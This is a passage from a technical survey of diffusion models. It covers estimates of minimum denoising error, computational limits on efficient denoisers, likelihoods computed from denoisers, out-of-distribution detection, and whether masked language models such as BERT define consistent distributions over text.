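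An exact calculation compares every noisy image with every clean one, and the estimate needs two to three noisy images for each clean one. For a collection of N clean images, the number of comparisons therefore grows with N², which is too many for large collections, so Xu and colleagues use random subsets. At low noise, nearly all the weight belongs to the clean image that produced the noisy image y. Leaving that clean image out of the subset ruins the estimate, but always including it makes the denoiser look too good. They therefore include it but divide its weight by a constant, in practice about 4N/n, where n is the size of the subset. On the two collections small enough for the full calculation, the corrected estimate was very close to the exact result.

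Xu and colleagues then compared the training errors of well-known diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with the estimated minimum. For most models, the gap was largest at intermediate noise, with σ between about 0.14 and 7.4. Models that predict the noise also had large gaps at high noise, where a small error in the predicted noise becomes a large error in the image.

### Which minimum matters?

Xu and colleagues estimate the empirical minimum, which is the error of a denoiser that has memorised the collection. They warn that reaching it would mean overfitting.

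The empirical minimum is, on average, no higher than the true one. If a training set is drawn at random and an image is then drawn from it, the image has the true data distribution. The best denoiser given the training set has extra information about the image, so its average error is at most the true minimum. Subtracting the empirical minimum from a model's error on new images therefore overstates the excess error on average.

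How much this estimate overstates the excess depends on the noise level. In the earlier example of two training points, +1 and −1, drawn from a standard Gaussian, the empirical minimum at σ = 1 is 0.45 and the true minimum is 0.5. At σ = 0.2 the empirical minimum is about one millionth and the true minimum is 0.038, so the estimate is useless there.

Xu and colleagues found that, for each of the real collections, the estimated minimum was close to zero below some critical noise level. This level was lower for ImageNet-64 than for a collection of faces at the same resolution, which they attribute to ImageNet-64 having more images. But the true minimum depends only on the distribution, not on the number of images collected, so a near-zero estimate at low noise mostly reflects the gaps between the examples.

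At high noise, the estimate of the minimum error is much more informative because many images contribute to each weighted average. Xu and colleagues trained models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters on ImageNet-64 and tested whether the error falls as a power of computation. At σ of about 80, subtracting the minimum from the error raised the correlation for a straight-line fit on logarithmic scales from 0.82 to 0.94. For the weighted total over noise levels, the gap between the error and the minimum was proportional to computation to the power −0.014, so ten times as much computation reduces the gap by only about 3%.

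Xu and colleagues also used the estimates to decide which noise levels to emphasise in training. On ImageNet-64, this improved the FID of one standard model from 2.44 to 2.25 and of another from 3.06 to 2.29. They did not try to close every gap. Smaller gaps went with worse FID around the critical noise level and with better FID at lower noise, which they see as a trade-off between noise levels. The comparison covers only four models, but it suggests that a small gap at a single noise level is not a reliable sign of a good model.

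For photographs, then, the true minimum error is at least the empirical minimum averaged over possible collections, and at most the lowest error any network has achieved on new images. At low noise, the lower bound is almost zero.

### When the best denoiser takes too long to compute

Even if we knew the minimum error exactly, there might be no practical program that can reach it. *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions* (Montanari and Vu, 2026) studies a distribution for which this appears to be true, even though sampling from it is trivial.

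Each sample is built from a list u of n numbers. In u, k positions chosen at random hold +1/√k or −1/√k, and the rest hold zero. The data point x is the n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢuⱼ, so it has k² non-zero entries. The average of all such tables is almost zero. A denoiser that always returns zero has an error of 1, because the squared entries of x always sum to 1.

When n is large and k is much smaller than n, the best denoiser's error stays close to 1 until the signal-to-noise ratio γ reaches about 2k log(n/k), then suddenly falls to almost zero. But the obvious way to compute the posterior mean is to weigh every possible table, and the number of tables grows exponentially with k.

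A denoiser is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n. For k much larger than √n but much smaller than n, the conjecture is that no efficient denoiser does noticeably better than returning zero when γ is below n/2. Above n/2, an efficient denoiser can do well by estimating u from the leading eigenvector of the noisy table. Work on related problems supports the conjecture, but it is unproven, like most claims that a problem is computationally hard.

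For n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, the two thresholds are about 92,000 and 500,000. Between them, the best denoiser recovers the table almost perfectly, but efficient denoisers apparently can't find it at all.

### Almost the best efficient denoiser, but the wrong samples

Montanari and Vu prove that, under this conjecture, an efficient denoiser can have almost the same error as any given efficient competitor and still generate completely wrong samples. They construct this denoiser by changing the competitor in two ways. Below the threshold n/2, the new denoiser returns zero whenever the competitor's output is not small. Above the threshold, it first tests whether the input contains a table and returns zero if the test finds none.

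On real noisy data these changes almost never matter. Below the threshold, the competitor's output is nearly always small, because it has learned nothing about x and a large output would only add error. Above the threshold, the test nearly always finds the table. The average squared difference between the two denoisers, integrated over all γ, is smaller than any fixed power of 1/n.

The changes make sampling fail. The sampler starts with pure noise. While γ is below n/2, the denoiser returns almost zero, so the sampler adds more noise and no table forms. Once γ passes n/2, the test detects no table in the noise, so the denoiser returns zero from then on. The sampler ends with a table of zeros instead of one of the random sparse tables, even if it takes smaller steps.

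This leaves open whether the very best efficient denoiser might sample correctly. Montanari and Vu rule that out for denoisers that meet three conditions:

- Their error is nearly the lowest that efficient denoisers can achieve, and rescaling their outputs would not reduce it appreciably.
- They return almost zero when the input is pure noise and γ is above the threshold.
- Above the threshold they are Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the noisy table changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

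Below the threshold, such a denoiser's outputs are so small that the sampler's path is statistically almost indistinguishable from pure noise. Some trace of a table may build up near the threshold, but the Lipschitz condition keeps the denoiser from amplifying it into a full table.

They make sure that the second condition holds by changing the data so that half the samples are zero. A denoiser then has to return almost zero on pure noise to have low error. Many neural networks with a limited number of layers and limited weights are Lipschitz. An efficient denoiser that is not Lipschitz might still sample correctly, but minimising the error would be a poor way to find it, since denoisers that sample wrongly have almost exactly the same error.

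They also prove a converse link between sampling and denoising. If an efficient sampler followed the exact reverse process closely enough, averaging many runs from the same noisy table would approximate the posterior mean. So if no efficient denoiser can approximate the posterior mean, no efficient sampler can follow that process accurately.

### Why this agrees with the upper bound

The upper bound on the KL divergence uses the denoiser's excess error over the true minimum, not over the error of the best efficient denoiser. Between the two thresholds, the true minimum is almost 0 and the best efficient denoiser's error is almost 1. With n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, half the area between the two error curves in this range is roughly 200,000 nats, so the samples could be completely wrong and still satisfy the bound.

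If every known denoiser has nearly the same error, comparing them cannot show whether they are all close to the minimum possible error or have all stopped at the same computational barrier.

The barrier also depends on how the data is represented. A diffusion model can generate the list u instead of the table, then multiply out the table from u. The posterior mean for u is easy to compute. Montanari and Vu caution that finding such a hidden structure from examples can be hard.

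### A numerical experiment

Montanari and Vu tested their prediction with n = 350 and k = 20, using data that were zero half the time. They trained a graph neural network on 30,000 samples and compared it with two versions of the eigenvector method. The network had the lowest error, but when γ was below n/2 = 175, none of the three did much better than the constant error of 0.5. All three worked reasonably well when γ was above 175.

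Nearly all the tables the network generated were close to zero, although half should have had squared entries summing to 1. The Wasserstein distance, here the smallest average distance the tables would have to move to match the data, was at least 0.48. The theory predicts 0.50 for large n.

In the experiment, the network denoises better than standard methods but samples badly. It is not clear that a computational gap is the cause at this size. There are about 10³⁸ possible tables, so the entropy of the data is about 44.4 nats. By the area formula for discrete data, the area under the minimum error curve is twice that, or 88.8. An error of 0.5 up to γ = 175 and zero afterwards would give an area of only 87.5, which is too small. The best denoiser therefore cannot be much better than the ideal efficient one, and much of the trained network's excess error may come from ordinary imperfections.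 The formula 2k log(n/k) would put the best denoiser's threshold at about 114, but it is accurate only for much larger tables.

### Bad denoising with correct samples

Montanari and Vu also construct the opposite case. At the start of each run, their denoiser uses the sampler's first random numbers to draw a table x′ from the correct distribution, then returns x′ at every step, whatever the noisy input. This pulls the sampler towards x′ until it ends there, so its samples have exactly the correct distribution.

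This construction is a terrible denoiser because the table x′ is unrelated to the table x from which the noisy test input was made. The average squared distance between them is close to 2 at every noise level, twice the error of always returning zero. The construction works for any distribution that one can sample directly and, unlike the circulating errors discussed earlier, does not need two dimensions. But it only loosely fits the definition of a denoiser, because its output depends on random numbers from the start of the run as well as on the noisy input. With those numbers held fixed, it would generate the same table every time.

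## What do the probabilities computed from denoisers look like in practice?

The area formula gives the log probability of a photograph by adding up denoising errors across noise levels. Researchers more often compute the log probability from the deterministic flow, which moves a point from noise to image without adding fresh noise.

### Following the flow

Because the flow has no randomness, we can track the density of a point by tracking volume. When the flow lowers the noise variance by δ, it moves y by ½δ s(y), where s is the score computed from the denoiser. A small region around y changes in volume by a factor of about 1 + ½δ tr ∇s(y). The region still holds the same probability, so the log density changes by −½δ tr ∇s(y). Adding up the steps gives

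log q(x) = log g(y_T) − ½ ∫ tr ∇s(y_t) dt, integrated from 0 to T

Here t is the noise variance σ², T is its largest value, y_t is the point at variance t on the path that leads to x, and g is the Gaussian density from which the flow starts. The trace tr ∇s is called the divergence of s. To compute the probability density of a photograph x, a researcher runs the flow backwards from x to y_T, adds up the divergence along the way and evaluates g at y_T. For Gaussian data of variance 4, the divergence is −1/(4 + t) everywhere, so the integral term is ½ ln((4 + T)/4). This exactly offsets the lower peak of g, which is wider than the data distribution.

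Researchers estimate the divergence from derivatives in a few random directions, just as they estimate the trace in Stein's formula. According to *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024), evaluating these derivatives takes roughly twice as much computation as evaluating the score. The steps also have to run one after another. In *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), computing the log probability of each small photograph took between 180 and 275 network evaluations.

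Integrating denoising errors needs no derivatives and can run in parallel, but it takes many draws of the noise and gives only an upper bound on the average −log p(x). The flow gives the exact density of its own distribution, apart from errors in the steps and in the estimated divergence. Guth and colleagues note that the choice between such methods can change the result by up to 0.5 bits per dimension.

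Karczewski and colleagues found a cheaper method for images that the stochastic sampler generates. A step that lowers the variance by δ and adds fresh noise √δ z changes the log density by about

½δ‖s(y)‖² + √δ s(y)·z

The terms with derivatives of s cancel, so the calculation uses only scores that the sampler has already computed. With an imperfect score, the result is too high on average, while the variational bound on the log probability is too low, so the average error of each is at most the difference between them. For two models trained on CIFAR-10, the new estimates had correlations above 0.99 with the flow's log probabilities.

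### Dual score matching

Guth and colleagues avoid integrating over noise levels by training a network that returns the energy directly. The network takes a noisy image y and the noise variance t, and returns one number U(y, t), which should equal the negative log density of the noisy data. Two losses train it. The first is ordinary denoising score matching, applied to the gradient of U with respect to the image:

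E‖∇U(y, t) − (y − x)/t‖²

The second concerns the derivative of U with respect to the noise variance. If we knew the clean image x, the negative log density of y would be ‖y − x‖²/2t + (d/2) log(2πt), and its derivative in t would be d/2t − ‖y − x‖²/2t². The derivative of the true energy at y is the posterior average of this expression, by the same argument that proved the score formula. A squared-error loss can therefore learn it from pairs of clean and noisy images:

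E[(∂U/∂t − d/2t + ‖y − x‖²/2t²)²]

In the example with Gaussian data of variance 4 and noise of variance 1, the derivative of the true energy with respect to the noise variance is 0.1 − 0.02y². The posterior average of (y − x)² is 0.04y² + 0.8, and subtracting half of this average from 0.5 gives the same derivative.

This second loss fixed the energy difference in the 1,000-dimensional mixture. With accurate derivatives in both y and t, we can get from one cluster to another while staying where there are data, by increasing the noise until the clusters merge, moving across, and reducing the noise again.

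Both losses constrain only derivatives, so they determine U up to a constant that is the same at every noise level. At the largest variance T, the noisy images are almost exactly Gaussian, with entropy (d/2) log(2πeT). Guth and colleagues shift U so that its average at T equals this entropy, which avoids computing the intractable integral for the normalising constant.

The energy is defined as U(y, t) = ½ y·N(y, t), where N is an ordinary image-to-image network. If multiplying the input y by any positive factor multiplies N's output by the same factor, and N's Jacobian with respect to y is symmetric, then the gradient of U with respect to y is exactly N. The energy network therefore keeps the properties that make N a good denoiser.

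### Results on ImageNet64

The first test was whether the energy network denoises as well as the ordinary score network on which it is based. Guth and colleagues trained both on ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. Some of the resulting PSNRs, in decibels, with pixel values between 0 and 1, are:

| σ | Score network | Energy network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00018 | 75.47 | 75.17 |
| 0.0056 | 47.19 | 47.25 |
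| 0.032 | 35.58 | 35.67 |
| 0.18 | 25.92 | 26.01 |
| 1 | 18.84 | 18.88 |
| 32 | −0.11 | 2.53 |

The energy network was slightly worse at the two lowest of nine noise levels and better at the other seven. The large difference at σ = 32 means little, because both networks did worse there than a plain mid-grey image, which would score at least 6 decibels.

Training the energy network took 120 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 32 hours for the score network. Once trained, the energy network computed the probabilities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds. Integrating the score network's denoising errors over 100 noise levels, with 10 draws of noise at each, would have taken at least 3 hours and 20 minutes.

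The average −log probability on test images was 3.36 bits per dimension. Earlier models in the same comparison range from 3.81 (Glow, 2018) to 2.99 (TarFlow, 2024), but Guth and colleagues caution against ranking models by such figures. ImageNet64 has two versions, and they used the one with smoother downsampling, which gives figures about 0.3 bits lower. The method used to convert a continuous density into probabilities for whole-number pixel values can change the result by another 0.1 to 0.5 bits. Some figures come from exactly normalised models and others are upper bounds, while 3.36 is an estimate that could be too high or too low. Because exp(−U) is not guaranteed to integrate to exactly one, a network of this kind could even score below the true entropy of the data.

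Guth and colleagues tested whether the probabilities of individual images are reliable by training pairs of networks on separate sets of photographs. With 10 photographs in each set, the two networks gave very different probabilities to the same image. With 100,000, the probabilities were nearly identical for every image. The networks needed the most data to agree on the most probable images. As with generated faces, agreement rules out a large dependence on the training sample, but both networks could still share a bias.

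### How much probability varies between photographs

Guth and colleagues found that, across greyscale versions of the 50,000 test images, the highest density was about 10^14,000 times the lowest. Many simple models of images predict instead that all typical images have nearly the same log probability, because in those models it is a sum of many independent contributions. Of the test images, the most probable show small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least probable are full of dense texture. Brightness hardly matters, but raising an image's contrast lowers its probability.

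A finite dataset can contain an image whose density is 10^14,000 times lower than another's, because density is probability per unit of volume. There are vastly more ways to arrange a dense texture than a small object on white, so the textured images together can be just as common.

Images also differ in how many directions they can vary in. Guth and colleagues define the effective dimension of an image x at noise level σ as the best denoiser's average squared error on noisy copies of x, divided by σ². It counts the directions in which the denoiser cannot separate noise from image. At a wide range of noise levels, this number ran from near 0 for some photographs to near 4,096, the number of pixels, for others. This is hard to reconcile with the common picture of photographs as lying on a surface of one fixed, low dimension. (Pixel values come in steps of 1/256, so the estimates at very low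 noise reflect the network as much as the photographs.)

Images that are easier to denoise have higher densities, and the area formula gives the size of the difference. If the effective dimensions of two images differ by k at every noise level from σ₁ to σ₂, that range contributes k ln(σ₂/σ₁) nats to the difference in their log densities. A difference of 2,000 from σ = 0.01 to σ = 0.1 therefore contributes a factor of 10^2,000 in favor of the image with the lower effective dimension.

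### Coloured noise

*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends dual score matching to coloured noise, which is stronger in some directions than in others. Many restoration problems amount to removing such noise. Undoing a blur amplifies the noise at high frequencies, so a blurred, noisy photograph is equivalent to a sharp one with extra high-frequency noise. A missing pixel is equivalent to a pixel with enormous noise.

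Their network takes the whole covariance matrix Σ of the noise in place of the variance t. The second loss now fits the derivative of the energy with respect to Σ, whose target is

½Σ⁻¹ − ½Σ⁻¹(y − x)(y − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹

Normalisation works as before, using the entropy of a Gaussian with large covariance. Zilberstein and colleagues allow only noise that is independent between pixels or between spatial frequencies, to keep the input manageable. This noise is enough for filling in missing regions and removing blur.

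The benefit of this network is that it gives an explicit posterior density. Bayes' rule gives p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y), where p(y) is usually unknown. The network computes both p(y) and, with Σ set to zero, p(x). It can also help when the type of damage is unknown, because one can compare the probability of the damaged image y under different choices of Σ. On faces, cats and ImageNet photographs, the restored images were as good as or better than those from established diffusion methods.

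### The most probable images

Karczewski and colleagues looked for the images with the highest density by taking noisy images at a chosen noise level and running the stochastic sampler's steps without adding fresh noise. This method finds the most probable clean image given the noisy one if the data is Gaussian, but only approximates it for photographs. Even so, on CIFAR-10 its outputs had a higher density than all 512 ordinary samples at each noise level tested.

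Starting from high noise, the method produced blank images. Moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training sets contained no cartoons, and low noise gave blurry pictures. In a second experiment, Karczewski and colleagues blurred test photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the model's log probability, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, log probability had a correlation of −0.97 with compressed file size, so images with smaller files tended to be more probable. But six sevenths of these images were artificially blurred, so the correlation may be weaker among ordinary photographs.

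A model can be good even if it assigns a high density to images that never occur. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the density at the centre is about 10^667 times the density at a typical sample, but samples practically never fall near the centre because the volume there is so small. Similarly, blank images each have a high density, but there are so few of them that a sampler practically never produces one.

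The exact density computed for a cartoon is doubtful, though, because the training data contain nothing like it. Guth and colleagues say that no theorem guarantees the accuracy of their learned energy away from the data. The ranking of real photographs is better supported, since networks trained on separate data agree on it. That ranking also favors simple images.

### Detecting unusual inputs

One use for a probability model is to flag inputs that differ from its training data, such as a medical scan from a faulty machine. The simplest rule, flagging images with a low probability, fails when the unusual images are simpler than the ordinary ones, because the model gives simpler images a higher probability.

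Shoushtari and colleagues measured how badly this rule works on four collections of images: celebrity faces, house numbers, and the everyday objects of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained on one collection and tried to detect images from another, for all twelve ordered pairs. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a random image from the other collection ranks as more unusual than a random one from the same collection as the training images, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking images by a diffusion model's log probability gave an average AUROC of 0.584. A typicality test, which looks for probabilities that are unusually high or low, averaged 0.701. Such tests may struggle because the probabilities of ordinary photographs vary so widely that few values are unusual.

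Their own method, EigenScore, uses the denoiser's uncertainty instead. It adds noise to the input at several levels and estimates the largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance, which is σ² times the denoiser's Jacobian. To avoid computing the Jacobian, it shifts the noisy input slightly in opposite directions and measures how much the output changes. It then compares the eigenvalues with those of the training images and adds up the differences. A large total means the denoiser's estimate is unusually uncertain.

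EigenScore averaged 0.869, compared with 0.817 for the best earlier method, which measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs the input. Its clearest success was distinguishing CIFAR-100 from a CIFAR-10 training set, where it scored 0.884 and log probability scored 0.558. But its average is somewhat inflated because Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the noise levels and the averaging on validation data. With one fixed setting, the average was 0.834.

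The theoretical case for EigenScore also has a gap. Shoushtari and colleagues argue from Verdú's identity that a denoiser must have a larger average error on unusual data than on the data it was trained on. The identity only shows that its error on the unusual data is larger than that of the best denoiser for those data. For example, the best denoiser for Gaussian data of variance 4 with noise of variance 1 multiplies the noisy value by 0.8. Its average error is 0.8 on those data but only 0.64 on data that are always 0. This may be why EigenScore scored only 0.683 at detecting house numbers, which are fairly simple images, with a model trained on CIFAR-100. The reconstruction method scored 0.870.

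### Why good probabilities do not guarantee good samples

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* shows that a model can produce terrible samples even when its probabilities are excellent. One example is a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from a very good model p and the other 99% from static. Its density at any photograph x is at least 0.01p(x), so its log loss is higher than p's by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For a 64 by 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, this limit is about 0.0005 bits per dimension, a hundredth of the difference between published models.

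The same argument applies to denoising. If p is the data distribution, Verdú's identity limits the integrated excess error of the mixture's best denoiser to 9.2. This denoiser is almost perfect on a photograph with moderate noise, because the evidence that the input is not static amounts to thousands of nats, while the prior odds against a photograph amount to only ln 99. It makes mistakes only when the noise is so heavy that a photograph and static look alike. Reverse diffusion starts at that noise level, and 99% of the time it produces static.

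If the static is replaced with a store of training photographs, nearly every sample looks real, and the log loss again rises by at most 4.6 nats. So you can't infer much about a model's log loss from how its samples look, or vice versa.

### Weighting the noise levels

Diffusion models show a milder version of this conflict, which depends on how training weights the noise levels. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that all the common training losses have the form

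½ ∫ w(γ) MSE(f, γ) dγ

and differ only in the weight w. The variational bound has w = 1. Flow matching, a popular variant in which the network learns the direction of the flow, has a weight proportional to σ, so it counts errors at σ = 0.01 a hundred times less than the bound does, relative to errors at σ = 1. The loss of Improved DDPM has a weight proportional to σ/(1 + σ²), which is largest at σ = 1 and falls on both sides.

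*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) compares two weightings of the denoising loss on the same network. Training on the variational bound gave a log loss of 3.70 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and an FID of 13.51. Training on a simpler loss that gives low noise less weight made the log loss slightly worse, at 3.75, but improved the FID to 3.17.

The first 1.78 of the 3.75 bits are enough to reconstruct a photograph with a typical error of 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 255. The other 1.97 bits, more than half, encode detail too fine to see. A network trained on the variational bound uses much of its capacity to model that detail.

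Kingma and Gao show that if the weight never falls as the noise rises, the loss is an average of variational bounds for data with different amounts of noise added. This is because a weight of 1 above some noise level and 0 below it gives the variational bound for data with that much noise added, and any weight that never falls is a sum of such steps. Giving low noise levels less weight in this way is therefore still a form of maximum-likelihood training, but on noisier data. This interpretation does not apply to the weight of Improved DDPM, which falls again above σ = 1.

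### Recent measurements

Esfandiari and colleagues tested where on the noise scale the conflict arises. They combined two existing CIFAR-10 models: EDM, built for image quality, and VDM, trained on the variational bound. EDM handles noise above some level and VDM handles the rest. They computed the log loss from the combined flow, so it is valid even though the two networks need not agree on one distribution. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the results were:

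| VDM used for σ below | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| 0.004 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 0.035 | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| 0.11 | 2.62 | 2.14 |
| 0.32 | 2.62 | 2.82 |
| 0.97 | 2.63 | 4.75 |
| Always | 2.64 | 9.37 |

Nearly all the improvement in log loss comes from noise levels below σ = 0.035, or about 4.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing the denoiser at those levels does not affect the FID. Above σ = 0.11, the choice of denoiser hardly affects the log loss but changes the FID more than fourfold. The difference between 2.62 and 2.64 bits is still about 43 nats per photograph, and a difference of 4.6 nats is already enough to spoil 99% of samples.

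The combination matches or beats each model on both measures, so a system can give both good probabilities and good samples. On 32 by 32 pixel ImageNet photographs, a combination also equalled VDM's 3.72 bits and had an FID of 6.58, compared with 7.38 for EDM and 9.85 for VDM. The conflict seems to come from training one network of limited capacity with one set of weights, and the combination avoids it by using two networks.

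The conflict between log loss and FID is still common in single models. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* reports that models with better log loss often have slightly worse FID. Xu and colleagues found that large errors at high noise spoil the samples, and that intermediate noise matters most for FID among models without such errors. This fits the table above.

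A lower denoising loss need not improve the FID. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) finds that an ensemble, which averages the scores of several networks, lowers the denoising loss but has little effect on image quality. The FID varied erratically when random errors were added to a score, in the range where ensembles usually change the loss. A small difference in FID between two denoisers is therefore weak evidence about which has the more accurate score.

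## Does the link hold for text and for other kinds of corruption?

The Gaussian formulas rely on gradients and averages, which don't make sense for words because nothing lies between "cat" and "dog". Researchers therefore usually corrupt text by splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replacing some of them with a mask symbol. For each masked position, the denoiser returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

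### Predicting hidden tokens

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log of the probability that the network gave to the true token. For a given set of visible tokens, this average is the entropy of the true conditional distribution plus the KL divergence of the prediction from it. The best prediction is therefore that conditional distribution. The entropy corresponds to the minimum error in the Gaussian case, and the KL divergence to the excess error.

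These conditional probabilities also replace the score. The score describes how the density changes between a noisy point and its neighbours, and the neighbours of a partly hidden text are the texts with one more token visible. Suppose the corruption hides each token independently with probability λ, the masking rate. If we fill in token v at one hidden position, the probability of the corrupted text changes by a factor of

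((1 − λ)/λ) p(v | visible tokens)

Jeon, Shin and colleagues build on this formula in *Information-Theoretic Discrete Diffusion* (2025) and credit it to Ou and colleagues. The masking rate appears only in the first factor, so a network can learn the conditional probabilities without receiving λ as an input.

### Two coins that always agree

Suppose two coins always show the same side, and heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability ½. The pair has 1 bit of entropy. If we hide one coin, a predictor that copies the visible coin is always right, so its loss is 0 bits. Copying would also always be right if heads-heads had probability 0.9, so perfect prediction of one hidden token gives no information about the relative probabilities of heads-heads and tails-tails. Denoisers at low noise are similarly insensitive to mode weights, though only approximately.

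The missing bit appears when both coins are hidden. The best prediction for either coin is then its overall probability of heads, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Once that coin is revealed, the other can be predicted with zero loss, so predicting and revealing the coins one at a time gives a total loss of 1 bit.

*Masked Language Modeling (MLM)* (McAllester, 2022) argues that one-token conditional probabilities determine the whole distribution if resampling one token at a time can lead from any text to any other. Two coins that always agree break this condition, because getting from heads-heads to tails-tails one coin at a time requires passing through a mismatched pair, which never occurs. If the coins disagree 1% of the time, the condition holds, but the odds of heads-heads against tails-tails are still hard to learn. For example, a model could have the right rate of disagreement but give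 heads-heads a probability of 0.891 and tails-tails 0.099, when each should have 0.495. The average log loss of its one-coin predictions would be only 0.018 bits above the minimum, while its KL divergence from the data would be 0.73 bits.

### Does BERT define a distribution over sentences?

Google trained BERT, a language model it introduced in 2018, by hiding 15% of the tokens in each block of text and having the model predict them. At that rate, the chance of hiding every token in a 100-token text is about 10⁻⁸², so BERT got practically no training in predicting tokens from little or no context.

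Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, argued that BERT nevertheless defines a distribution over sentences of a given length. They summed the network's unnormalised scores for each token given all the others, and treated the total as an unnormalised log probability. This makes a Markov random field, a distribution defined by multiplying positive functions of the variables. They took BERT's one-token predictions to be the conditional probabilities of this distribution. Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly hides one token and draws a replacement from its conditional distribution, would then generate sentences from it. People rated the fluency of such sentences on a four-point scale. The smaller BERT scored 2.65 and the larger one 2.37, compared with 2.80 for GPT, a left-to-right model. The BERT sentences were more diverse than GPT's.

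The argument in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak* contained a mistake, which Cho later acknowledged after colleagues at New York University pointed it out. The derivation ignored the fact that changing one token changes the network's scores for all the other tokens. The Markov random field exists, but BERT's predictions are not its conditional probabilities, and they may not be the conditional probabilities of any joint distribution.

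*CONTESTS* (2024) illustrates such a contradiction with two words, each either "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives the second word a 0.9 probability of being "yes", and the first word a 0.9 probability of being "yes" if the second is "yes". Then "yes yes" has probability 0.81. Suppose the same model also gives the first word a 0.1 probability of being "yes", and the second word a 0.1 probability of being "yes" if the first is "yes". Calculated in this order, "yes yes" has probability 0.01.

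Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, compared ways of building a joint distribution for two hidden tokens from BERT's predictions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 20 is as bad as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. On 1,000 image captions and similar sentences, the smaller BERT gave:

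| Joint distribution for the two tokens | Random pairs | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent predictions with both tokens hidden | 19.0 | 74.7 |
| Markov random field | 21.7 | 126.1 |
| Chained ratios of one-token predictions | 22.6 | 589.0 |
| Joint distribution with the closest conditionals | 12.7 | 21.6 |

The third method recovers the exact joint distribution if one exists, so its poor results suggest that BERT's predictions are inconsistent. The fourth method searches for the joint distribution whose conditional probabilities are closest to BERT's in KL divergence. Its one-token predictions were slightly better than BERT's own for adjacent tokens in these sentences (perplexity 13.3 versus 13.8). Each example required over 28,000 runs of BERT, so none of the last three methods is practical for whole sentences.

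Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*. They replaced two tokens in a text, first in one order and then in the other, and for each order added up the model's log probability ratios for the two replacements. If a joint distribution exists, the two totals must be equal. In 300 tests per model, they differed by an average of 0.64 to 0.80 nats for five models of the BERT type, so the relative probability of the original and final texts typically differed by a factor of about two between the two orders. The difference was exactly zero for GPT-2, as it must be for a model that computes the probability of a text from left to right.

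Gibbs sampling still has a unique long-run distribution if every token always has positive probability, even when the model's predictions are inconsistent. But that distribution's conditional probabilities need not match the model's predictions, and the sampler can take a very long time to reach it. Sana and colleagues found that BERT's samples stayed close to one topic for hundreds or thousands of steps. They also tried 200 texts of 100 tokens, each containing 90 exclamation marks, and in every case the next step was expected to add more exclamation marks.

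Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* that hiding more tokens at once makes learning more efficient, assuming that the model family contains the true distribution and that the loss scores the hidden tokens jointly. They also bounded the variance of the learned parameters by a constant times the variance under maximum likelihood. The constant is large when the corresponding Gibbs sampler is slow. This bound is the discrete counterpart of Koehler and colleagues' result about score matching and sparse cuts. For two coins that always agree, hiding one coin at a time makes the constant infinite, while hiding both gives maximum likelihood.

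### Hiding tokens at every rate

Masked diffusion models train on every masking rate from 0 to 1, which makes their prediction loss a bound on the probability of a whole text. This works because masking at rate λ is equivalent to giving each token an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and hiding the tokens whose number is below λ. As λ falls from 1 to 0, the tokens appear one at a time in a random order.

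Write q_σ(x) for the probability of the text x when the network fills in tokens in the order σ. By the chain rule of probability, −log q_σ(x) is the sum of −log c over the tokens, each predicted just before it appears. When λ falls by a small amount dλ, each hidden token has a chance dλ/λ of appearing. Averaging over all orders gives

average of −log q_σ(x) = ∫ (1/λ) E[sum of −log c over hidden tokens] dλ

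where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The right side is BERT's loss, averaged over all masking rates with weight 1/λ, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes. For the two coins, both are hidden with probability λ², at a cost of 2 bits, and a single hidden coin costs nothing. The integral of 2λ is 1 bit, the entropy of the pair.

A generator that picks its order at random produces x with probability q(x), the average of q_σ(x) over the orders σ. The negative log of an average is never more than the average of the negative logs, so the loss is an upper bound on −log q(x). Suppose a network copies a visible coin correctly, but when both are hidden it gives heads a probability of 0.5 for the first coin and 0.9 for the second. Heads-heads then has probability 0.5 if the first coin is revealed first, 0.9 if the second is, and 0.7 if the order is random. On the fair pair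 of coins, the masked loss is 1.37 bits, while the generator's log loss is 1.13 bits.

If the predictions are the true conditional probabilities, every order gives the same p(x) and the bound is exact. *The Loss Floor of Denoising Score Matching* (2026) points out that the lowest possible average loss is therefore the entropy of the data. The excess above it is the average of KL(p‖q_σ) over all orders σ. Verdú's identity for Gaussian noise needs a denoiser that matches one distribution q at every noise level. The masked version holds for any predictor, but with a separate distribution q_σ for each order. As with photographs, nobody knows the entropy of text, so the excess is unknown.

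### The discrete information relations

Jeon and colleagues state the discrete counterparts of the I-MMSE relation. Let I(λ) be the mutual information between the clean text and the partly hidden text, and let mdce(λ) be the lowest possible cross-entropy, summed over the hidden tokens. Then

dI/dλ = −mdce(λ)/λ

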